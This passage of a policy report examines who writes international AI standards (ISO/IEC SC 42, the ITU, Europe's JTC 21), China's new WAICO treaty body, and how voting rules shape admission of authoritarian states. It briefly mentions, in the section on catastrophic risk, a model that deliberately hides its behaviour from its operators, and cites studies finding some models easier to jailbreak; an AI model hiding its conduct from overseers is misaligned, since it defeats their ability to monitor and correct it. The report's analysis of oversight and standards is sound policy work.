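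Equipment bans are harder to judge because a network's buyer has to trust the supplier for years, through software updates and repairs, and no technical standard can rule out that a government will order the supplier to help it spy. A state can reasonably consider this risk when it buys equipment, but the risk does not by itself justify keeping the supplier's engineers out of a committee whose drafts everyone can read.

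China's own practice also weakens its complaint. Its government rewards companies for submitting proposals and once tried to make WAPI compulsory. Western governments have moved in the same direction. Barrett points out that the American, Australian and European standards strategies all say standards should reflect national interests or values.

In their 2023 study, Baron and Kanevskaia warned that Chinese companies might lose interest in Western-led bodies and global standards could then split. This has not happened in mobile networks. 3GPP scheduled working group meetings in China for May 2026 and a plenary in Boston for that December, and Chinese and American companies share the leadership of the groups preparing 6G.

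## Who writes international AI standards

Three organisations do most of the formal work on international AI standards. SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee, covers all kinds of AI. Several ITU study groups cover AI alongside other subjects. CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used by employers, schools and courts. JTC 21 is a regional committee, but any company that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU has good reason to follow its standards.

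| | SC 42 | ITU | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 50 participating national bodies, plus observers | 194 states; over 1,000 companies and universities | European national standards organisations, including Britain's |
| Leadership | Chair from Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary; American secretariat | Standardization bureau under Seizo Onoe of Japan; a separate chair for each study group | Sebastian Hallensleben as chair (January 2025); Danish secretariat |
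| Main subjects | Management systems, data quality, terminology, testing | AI in networks, video analysis, help for developing countries | Ten requirements of the AI Act |
| Published standards | At least 45 | No single total, because AI texts are spread across study groups | Key AI Act standards still unfinished in October 2025 |

### The ISO/IEC committee

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025, about a third of them from developing countries, and more than 800 individual experts. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) reports more than 50 participating members a year later.

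The committee had published 40 standards by September 2025 and was working on 61 more. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* later listed a total of 45. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its use of AI by setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing the results. An auditor can certify an organisation that does this. In 2025 SC 42 added guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people (42005) and rules for the auditors (42006). It has also published standards on data quality, unwanted bias and ways to explain a model's output.

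The chair, Wael William Diab, is a vice president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm in the United States. He has led SC 42 since its creation, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The business plan lists him as American, so his position counts toward the United States if chairs are grouped by national body but toward Huawei if they are grouped by employer. ANSI gave him a medal in 2025 for promoting cooperation between standards bodies, which suggests that it does not regard him as a threat.

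SC 42 also fills eleven convenor posts. A convenor runs a working group and judges whether its experts agree. The business plan assigns three of these posts to Ireland, two to Japan, and one each to China, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Switzerland. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written three months later, lists a second post for China, in the data working group, which the plan assigns to the United States. The post may have changed hands, or one of the lists may be wrong. Either way, China holds one or two of the eleven posts, far fewer than the alarm about its influence would suggest.

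Counting convenors by country again obscures who employs them. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA among the convenors. It also described Marta Janczarski, who edited ISO/IEC 42001, as a Microsoft employee. The business plan lists her under Ireland, as convenor of the group on foundational standards.

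ISO's list of liaisons, which can comment but not vote, includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Parliament.

### China's committee and its projects

China takes part in SC 42 through a domestic committee that covers the same subjects. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state institute. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the committee's meetings in December 2025. SESEC reports that over 100 of its experts are registered in SC 42, roughly one in eight of the total, and that they have led eleven projects there:

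| Subject | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Data and knowledge | Data quality process (5259-4); knowledge engineering (5392) | Adding knowledge to pretrained models (25872-1) |
| Performance and computing | Testing classifiers (TS 4213); computing devices (TR 17903); computational approaches (TR 24372) | Wider performance tests (4213); efficient training (TS 42112) |
| Models and risk | Controllability of automated systems (TS 8200) | Describing models (25623); risks of generative AI (TS 25568) |

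That amounts to 15% of the standards SC 42 had published by September 2025 and 8% of those in progress. The subjects are mostly technical, and none of the titles concerns surveillance or control of information. An expert who leads a project writes the draft, but other national bodies still have to vote for it, as China discovered with WAPI.

China is building a much larger set of standards at home. Its national AI programme grew from 280 to 344 published and planned standards in the second half of 2025. The government had aimed to create at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and to take part in at least 20 international ones. SESEC, which the EU and the European standards bodies fund, concludes that China treats AI standards as "a core instrument of national industrial and technology policy". The committee's own plans support this, as it wants closer ties with ANSI, ETSI,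 the ITU and others to create opportunities abroad for Chinese products.

Chinese national standards do not always match the international ones. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are helping to write the international specification on the risks of generative AI and have drafted a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They told the December meeting that they would borrow the international framework but change most of the technical content to suit Chinese conditions. Many attendees wanted to publish the national standard first to gain a "first-mover advantage".

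A company that follows the international specification could therefore still fail a Chinese test. Nine Chinese documents on how AI agents identify themselves and communicate could create a similar problem. They are guidance for now, but experts at the meeting said some might become mandatory. Foreign makers of AI products would then face the kind of requirement that started the dispute over WAPI.

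### Corporate weight in the European committee

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to The European Files, a policy magazine. The Commission did not ask ETSI. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the EU thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI.

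JTC 21 did not keep them out. The campaign group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they took part in the committee:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and almost a quarter for American ones. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample, had four representatives, as many as Microsoft or IBM. Two more people had recently left Huawei for other organisations. Huawei was therefore well represented for a single company, but its representatives made up only a small part of the committee.

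These figures are rough. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search missed many of them. The sample may also include too many consultants, who can advertise their membership to attract clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertised theirs. The Commission accepted the main finding, that industry supplied most of the participants. It called this a normal feature of technical standards and said civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws.

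A headcount is also a poor guide to who decides. National delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts, and a multinational can join the committee behind the delegation in any country where it has an office. Huawei, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sat on both the French and British committees. Civil society had two of the British committee's 89 seats. An expert with long experience of AI standards recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager."

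Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader must present the position the national committee has agreed on, so Microsoft could not simply cast three countries' votes. But the leader usually has more time for the work than other members and can influence the committee's position. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, thought large companies had more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups did all they could.

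Outsiders can hardly check any of this. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle and points to the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, but that code forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting or who those people work for. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, which raised the complaint with the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

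The standards are also late. The Commission wanted them in 2025, but that October CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the most important ones.

### Security contractors on both sides

China's committee includes companies that sell to the police. Huawei, which sold Uganda its face recognition cameras, is leading work on a Chinese standard for grading how well companies use AI. But SESEC's report does not list the committee's members, so it does not show whether specialist camera makers such as Dahua belong.

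The European evidence has the same gap. Corporate Europe Observatory found several JTC 21 experts who worked, or had worked, on AI for NATO, national armed forces, intelligence services or security contractors, but it did not name the contractors. It also found that Oracle had people on the committee. Oracle is an American database company that began as a CIA project, and the group accuses it of helping with "mass surveillance". Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell to defence and security agencies, were represented too.

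On both sides, the known participants are large technology companies for which security agencies are one group of customers among many. Hallensleben could not recall any military or defence agenda in JTC 21. His deputy, Patrick Bezombes, expected that armed forces would have to use civilian AI standards because they lacked the people to write their own.

The AI Act excludes military systems but covers many that handle biometric data. A company that sells face recognition to European police would have a direct interest in how JTC 21 defines accuracy or human oversight. Specialist surveillance companies have less to gain from SC 42's general standards, because ISO and IEC have a separate subcommittee for biometrics.

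### How a definition of risk carries a political choice

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", following ISO's general standards on management. The effect may be good or bad, and it matters for how it bears on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

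An invented example shows why the difference matters. A company sells software that ranks job applicants. A new feature would probably earn it €2 million a year, but would also make the software wrongly reject 300 qualified disabled applicants. The company expects these rejections to cost it €400,000 in legal claims and lost customers.

1. Under ISO's definition, the company may set the expected income against the expected costs. It comes out €1.6 million ahead, records its reasoning and keeps the feature.
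2. Under the AI Act's definition, the company has to consider how likely the applicants are to suffer harm and how serious it would be. The €2 million does not enter the calculation, and the company must reduce the harm to an acceptable level.
3. The act does not say whether 300 wrongful rejections are acceptable, or 30. The people who write the standard can set a limit or leave the choice to the company.

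A purely technical text can determine whether a company may weigh its profits against other people's rights. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit the AI Act on this point.

The example makes ISO's definition look more cynical than it is. A company can make the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the company to assess the consequences for individuals and society. The definition permits the trade-off without recommending it. It is also much older than the AI committee, so its wording is not evidence that technology companies lobbied for it.

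According to the same expert, American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, which would have spared firms that already followed it a second set of rules. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the act required. The dispute delayed that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof.

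The episode also shows the advantage of getting involved early. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards that meet European needs, and more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. A company or government that shapes a definition at SC 42 can later defend it in Europe as the existing international consensus.

### The ITU and the American campaign

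The United States has made AI standards a matter of foreign policy. In July 2025 the White House complained in *America's AI Action Plan* that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

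The complaint about surveillance standards applies to the ITU, where Chinese companies wrote most of the camera standards, although the study group had dropped the face recognition draft four years earlier. It applies much less to SC 42, where Chinese experts lead about one project in nine and the work has little to do with surveillance.

The ITU's mandate for AI comes from Resolution 214, which its members adopted in 2022 based on proposals from the United States, Canada and European governments. The ITU has since built a large AI programme, which its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) divides into practical solutions, training, and standards and policy. Egypt, which V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit both class as authoritarian, led a separate resolution on technical help with AI for developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of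 UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

Before the Doha conference in November 2026, the United States proposed rewriting the ITU's resolution on artificial intelligence, which it had helped to create. The proposal, described in the consultant Anthony Rutkowski's CircleID commentary *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. It would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Five other proposals, which Rutkowski considered modest, came from African governments, Arab governments, European governments, Australia, and China jointly with India and Vietnam.

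The American proposal is consistent with the action plan. A government that wants to reduce Chinese influence over AI rules can try to win votes at the ITU or to keep the ITU from working on AI. But a ban would also have applied to European and African members, including those that wanted the ITU's help in writing their own AI laws.

Governments at the conference reached consensus on AI. They agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable" use, support international AI standards and good practice, and help developing countries acquire the necessary skills, according to the closing announcement reproduced in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). The announcement uses the term "AI" throughout, which suggests that the attempt to rename it failed. It does not mention ethics or regulation in connection with AI. That may mean the United States won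 part of its argument, or only that the ITU chose uncontroversial wording for the press. The revised resolution would show which, but it is in the restricted Final Acts.

### Management standards and catastrophic risk

Most of the standards described so far concern how an organisation manages AI. A standard on catastrophic risk would be more specific. To address the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, it would have to define a test, set a result that counts as dangerous, and state what the developer must do if a model reaches it. It might also specify how to protect the model from theft, or how to check that operators can still shut it down.

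ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify any dangerous ability to test for or any result at which development must stop. A developer can earn a certificate for a well-run process without showing that its model is safe. Hallensleben similarly said that standards in general tend to cover processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

SC 42's technical specification on controllability, TS 8200, comes closer. It deals with how an operator can observe an automated system and take control of it. Chinese experts led the project, so China helped produce an international text on one of the subjects most relevant to advanced AI, where little else existed. But the specification covers automated systems in general, and a model that deliberately hid its behaviour from its operators would be a different problem.

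The committee is also working on functional safety, the testing of AI systems, the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. Its plan mentions artificial general intelligence only once, as a "potential AGI related topic" for one working group in five years or more. On that timetable, the work would begin in late 2030 at the earliest.

For the most capable models, the EU chose a different instrument, a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it with the companies and other groups. The final version, published in July 2025, has a chapter on severe risks, including weapons and loss of control, which asks developers to test their models and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The chapter is more relevant to catastrophe than anything SC 42 has published, but the code is voluntary, and companies set many of the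 thresholds themselves. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that some workshops with the chairs were open only to model developers.

China has begun to standardise tests of large models. In December 2025 it published three national standards for large models, covering general requirements, evaluation and service quality. Siemens was the only foreign company to help write the first two. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance with 1,439 members has released a testing system called AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. SESEC calls the system comprehensive but does not list its tests, so its relevance to catastrophic risk is unclear.

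The word "safety" can also mean different things. China wrote its three standards to support rules on generative AI that require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values". A test based on those rules could fail a model for criticising the government. If China proposed such a test internationally, other countries would have to separate the parts that measure danger from those that measure political obedience. The titles of China's SC 42 projects don't suggest that it has proposed one.

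For now, AI companies and government institutes run most tests for catastrophic risk, using methods that no standards body has approved. Some of the institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which China has not joined.

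## Which states belong to which international AI bodies

Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In July 2026 China, Russia and 27 other states signed a treaty to set up a separate body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue that every UN member may attend.

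### A network, a treaty organisation and a UN forum

Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They adopted a mission statement rather than a treaty. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British announcements mention no admission procedure, voting rule or common budget. A new member presumably needs the agreement of the existing ones, and each institute pays for its own work.

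At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members presented their first joint guidance, which is voluntary and written for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, and get a model to perform at its best. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the members will next work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

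WAICO is a conventional international organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and foreign minister Wang Yi signed the treaty for China on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the treaty article by article. Any state may apply, and the treaty sets no criteria, but WAICO's Council approves each application. The Council takes decisions as follows:

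1. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. With 29 members, that means 20.
2. Those present try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 20 vote, it needs 14. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which falls just short of two-thirds.

No member of WAICO, including China, has a veto. WAICO will charge its members according to the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes of countries plus one for the least developed. It may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. A company that sells surveillance cameras could therefore become a donor, but not a voting member.

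The WAICO treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it in November 2026, according to a blog post based on a foreign ministry briefing (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). The ministry's spokesman said China was "taking the lead", which suggests that few if any other signatories had ratified by then. If WAICO began with three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other's vote would decide the matter.

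The number of signatories is also slightly uncertain. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to 37, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names them all. The Chinese foreign ministry counts 38 but did not name the additional state in the briefing Mchunu reports. SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 states cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but national population figures put their share of the population at about 40%.

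The UN General Assembly created its panel and dialogue in August 2025. The panel consists of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, so it has no member states. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Magliveras points out that neither UN body can make binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

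| | The Network | WAICO | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Mission statement, November 2024 | Treaty, July 2026 | General Assembly Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | 29 founding signatories, at least eight more since | All 193 UN members in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel |
| Admission | No procedure in the British announcements | Any state, with the Council's approval | Automatic for states; the General Assembly appoints the experts |
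| Decisions | Agreement among the institutes | Consensus, otherwise two-thirds of votes cast | No binding decisions |
| Funding | The institutes' own budgets | Members' dues, gifts and income from projects | UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Tasks | Methods for testing advanced models | Training, access to technology, matching suppliers with buyers, aligning rules and standards | Scientific reports; discussion among governments |

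WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI, and most of the tasks it gives the organisation concern economic development. But they also include coordinating governance rules and technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the post-Soviet communications body, lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's functions.

The 37 signatories of the WAICO treaty hold 37 of the 194 votes at an ITU assembly, but there is no sign yet that they vote together. On the ITU's AI resolution in November 2026, China made a joint proposal with Vietnam, which had signed the treaty, and India, which had not.

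### Regime type and alignment

The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2024 sorts 167 countries and territories into four classes. "Hybrid" regimes hold elections with serious irregularities. The index covers every country in the Network and all but two of the 37 named WAICO signatories:

| Class | The Network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | 4: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan | None |
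| Flawed democracy | 4: France, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 6: Brazil, Indonesia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Serbia, South Africa |
| Hybrid | 1: Kenya | 5: Georgia, Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia |
| Authoritarian | None | 24, including China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Vietnam and Ethiopia |
| Not covered | None | 2: Brunei, Dominica |

Authoritarian states signed the treaty at a higher rate than democracies. Of the 60 states that the index classes as authoritarian, 24 (40%) signed, compared with six of the 71 democracies (8%). V-Dem classes both Serbia and Singapore as electoral autocracies, so using its classifications would make some changes to these lists. By its measure, the Network already includes a non-democratic state.

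But 36 authoritarian states were not on the list. They include Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which all have close security ties with the United States. In January 2026, Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

Alignment with Washington or Beijing explains these cases better. The United States and its treaty allies make up seven of the Network's nine countries. The other two are Kenya, which the United States named a "major non-NATO ally" in 2024, and Singapore, which hosts American warships. Nine governments issued a joint declaration on AI through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, and all nine have signed the WAICO treaty. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the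 declaration. India also belongs to the Shanghai group but is absent from both the declaration and WAICO.

Income separates the two bodies about as well. In 2025, the World Bank classed every country in the Network except Kenya as high-income, but only Russia, Oman and Brunei among the 37 WAICO states. A poor democracy such as Lesotho may simply want what WAICO offers. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Many WAICO states are poor, authoritarian and close to China, so the membership lists alone cannot show which of the three mattered most.

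### States in more than one camp

Kenya is the only state in both the Network and WAICO. It can help decide how institutes should test advanced models, and it can also receive Chinese training and equipment and vote on any standards WAICO adopts. It could argue in each body for methods it has learned in the other. The other Network members will have to consider what they tell a partner that also works with China.

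Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Pax Silica, the American group, wants Kazakhstan's critical minerals. In Shanghai, President Tokayev offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office, according to a machine-written summary by Caixin Global (2026). While it remains in both groups, Kazakhstan can use each side's offers to get better terms from the other.

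Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed the WAICO treaty and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works through the OECD. SESEC describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to that partnership.

The United States has considered stopping countries from joining both American and Chinese AI initiatives. In August 2026 the press obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents it as telling the 35 that they cannot also join China's framework.

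That is probably the purpose, but the draft's wording is vaguer. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the draft names neither China nor WAICO, and that Washington had not sent it by mid-August. An ultimatum could also backfire, because a country that wants cheap models and training may decide that the American group, which focuses on supply chains, offers too little to justify giving them up.

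### China's path from Bletchley to Shanghai

Chinese state media have presented WAICO as an answer to exclusion from earlier AI initiatives. In a July 2025 commentary, CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international arm, described three such initiatives as "partial and often exclusionary": the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN advisory body. These examples only weakly support the complaint, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit of November 2023 and two Chinese experts sat on the UN body. Only the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, left China out.

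Xi Jinping had also launched China's own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, before Bletchley. It asked states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. SESEC traces WAICO to that initiative. The Network did not exist for another year, so it cannot have prompted China's original plan.

Being invited to the Bletchley summit seems to have encouraged China to build its own AI safety body. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It found that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. After the summit, a group of well-connected experts worked to create a Chinese counterpart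 to the new British and American institutes.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, three months after the Network's first meeting. The association brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

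Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to be set up for testing models itself, though several of its members test whether models could help someone make dangerous chemicals or give answers that harm China's national image. The association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

WAICO's treaty does not include the Network's work of testing advanced models among its functions, so exclusion from the Network was probably not the main reason for creating WAICO. CnAISDA, the Chinese body designed to work with the Network's institutes, has not replaced them either.

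Other countries with suitable institutions are also outside the Network. India is not a member, while Canada and France are, although all three have similar AI safety institutes built from existing organisations. Neither China nor the Network has published a Chinese application or a refusal, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly China was excluded.

Exclusion probably mattered more for recruiting WAICO's other members. No country had announced before July 2026 that it would join. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that AI was leaving behind. That message had some basis, as 36 of the 37 signatories had no part in the Network. UN secretary-general António Guterres said at the opening of the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's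 *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China therefore had its own reasons to found WAICO, and the narrow membership of Western bodies gave it a good argument with other states. An invitation to the Network might have improved contact between testing institutes but probably would not have stopped China from founding WAICO.

### The case for admitting authoritarian states

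China has several leading AI developers, and people all over the world use their models. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face quoted by ChinaTechNews. Over 2026, Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly. Still, a safety standard that Chinese developers ignored would leave out a large share of the models that people can run on their own computers.

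Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, notes in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it led developers to test more rigorously.

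Rivals have made useful safety agreements before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions and provocations between their warships, although neither trusted the other. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the Shanghai conference, cites this agreement as a model for AI. Graylin proposes a common vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests whose results the United States and China would both accept. Several people he met in Shanghai suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety testing like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

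Admitting a state to an international AI body does not by itself make the body's rules binding on that state. China signed the Bletchley Declaration without taking on any duty that another state could enforce. To bind Chinese developers, the Chinese government would have to accept a specific obligation and enforce it at home. It is very unlikely to do so if China had no part in writing the obligation.

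According to Graylin, Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with politically sensitive content, so proposals about loss of human control over AI are unlikely to succeed. He thought cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks was more promising. In the same collection, Paul Triolo wrote that attitudes to loss of control were starting to change and called Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking.

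Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps China's most capable tester of advanced models, can legally demand access to other companies' unreleased models. The laboratory develops its own models too, so it would be judging its competitors. If the Network invited China to join, it is not obvious which Chinese organisation could promise independent test results.

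### The case against

The clearest danger is Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. The group decides by consensus, and Russia has been a member from the start. Russia can therefore block a new control on, for example, chipmaking machines, even if other members want it because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

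Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often Russia has used its veto. But other governments have stopped relying on the group. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment in coordination with like-minded countries, without waiting for agreement within the group. The veto delayed common controls and made them less uniform but did not prevent them.

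The precedent is a stronger argument against deciding by consensus than against Russian membership. At ISO, no single country could have saved or blocked the NSA's ciphers, and opponents needed eight votes. An AI safety body that decided by a two-thirds majority could admit Russia without giving it a veto. But a state that is repeatedly outvoted may leave or ignore the result.

Governments can also weaken a text without vetoing it, and democracies do this too. The preamble of the Council of Europe's AI convention refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations, but ENSURED, a research project on global governance, found that the negotiators still made trade-offs to reach consensus. The treaty lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, which develop most AI, and exempts activities that protect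 national security. Including China and Russia would add their objections to those that democracies already have.

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of Article 19 argues that institutions gradually shape what counts as good practice by training officials and setting standards, regardless of what is in their founding texts. He thinks WAICO can make state control of information seem normal, and that its members can then promote China's approach in more influential bodies. The treaty's limit to civilian AI would not prevent this, because police cameras and censorship software are civilian technology.

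The same could happen in a body that democracies founded. A government could point to its membership as proof that its use of AI was responsible, much as critics feared that China would use ITU approval for its surveillance products. Membership would provide little cover if the body only measures whether a model can help make a nerve agent, but much more if it declares whole systems "trustworthy".

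Evidence of WAICO's influence is still limited. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Blablová thinks WAICO mainly groups together development projects that China already ran with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards are more likely to spread with Chinese models and equipment than through WAICO documents. Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions but finds that the programme mostly matches the UN's aims. He recommends that Western states engage with WAICO instead of boycotting it.

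### Tiers and conditions

Several existing arrangements fall between full membership and exclusion. WAICO's Council may grant observer status to any state or intergovernmental organisation. Graylin suggests that Western governments use this option and join technical work on testing standards. An observer could see WAICO's plans without endorsing them, but could not vote against a standard it disliked.

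Other organisations divide their members by what they pay. Under its treaty, the Global Green Growth Institute, which advises developing countries on environmental policy, counts a state as a "contributing member" if it gives at least $15 million in core funding over three years, or $10 million over the first two. All others are "participating members". This would be a poor model for AI safety, because a rich authoritarian state could buy a place in the upper tier.

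Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* identifies further choices, including weighted votes and special majorities for particular decisions. An invented example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose an AI safety body has 30 members, of which ten are authoritarian and vote together:

1. If decisions need unanimity, any one of the ten can block a proposal.
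2. If decisions need two-thirds, a proposal passes with 20 votes. The ten cannot block it on their own, but they can with one ally.
3. The body could also require a majority among the five members that host the leading developers, including the United States and China. China could not block a proposal alone, but two others would have to join it. The same would be true of the United States.

The third rule would give the countries with the most advanced AI more say without giving any of them a veto. But China or the United States could still be outvoted on a rule for its own companies, and would then have little reason to apply that rule.

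A body could also admit states on conditions such as reporting serious AI incidents or letting outside experts test models. This would be easier to defend than a test of democracy, which would force the Network to expel Kenya if it used the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification, or Singapore if it used V-Dem's. A rule about conduct would apply to every member, including the United States. But the members would need some way to check compliance, and governments seldom let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology.

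Another option is to choose members separately for each subject. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, draws on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperation in specific areas instead of a comprehensive agreement on principles. China could then join a group on reporting accidents while staying outside one that shares dangerous test questions. The drawback would be more bodies and therefore more opportunities for forum shopping.

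### Britain's plan for a G20 compact

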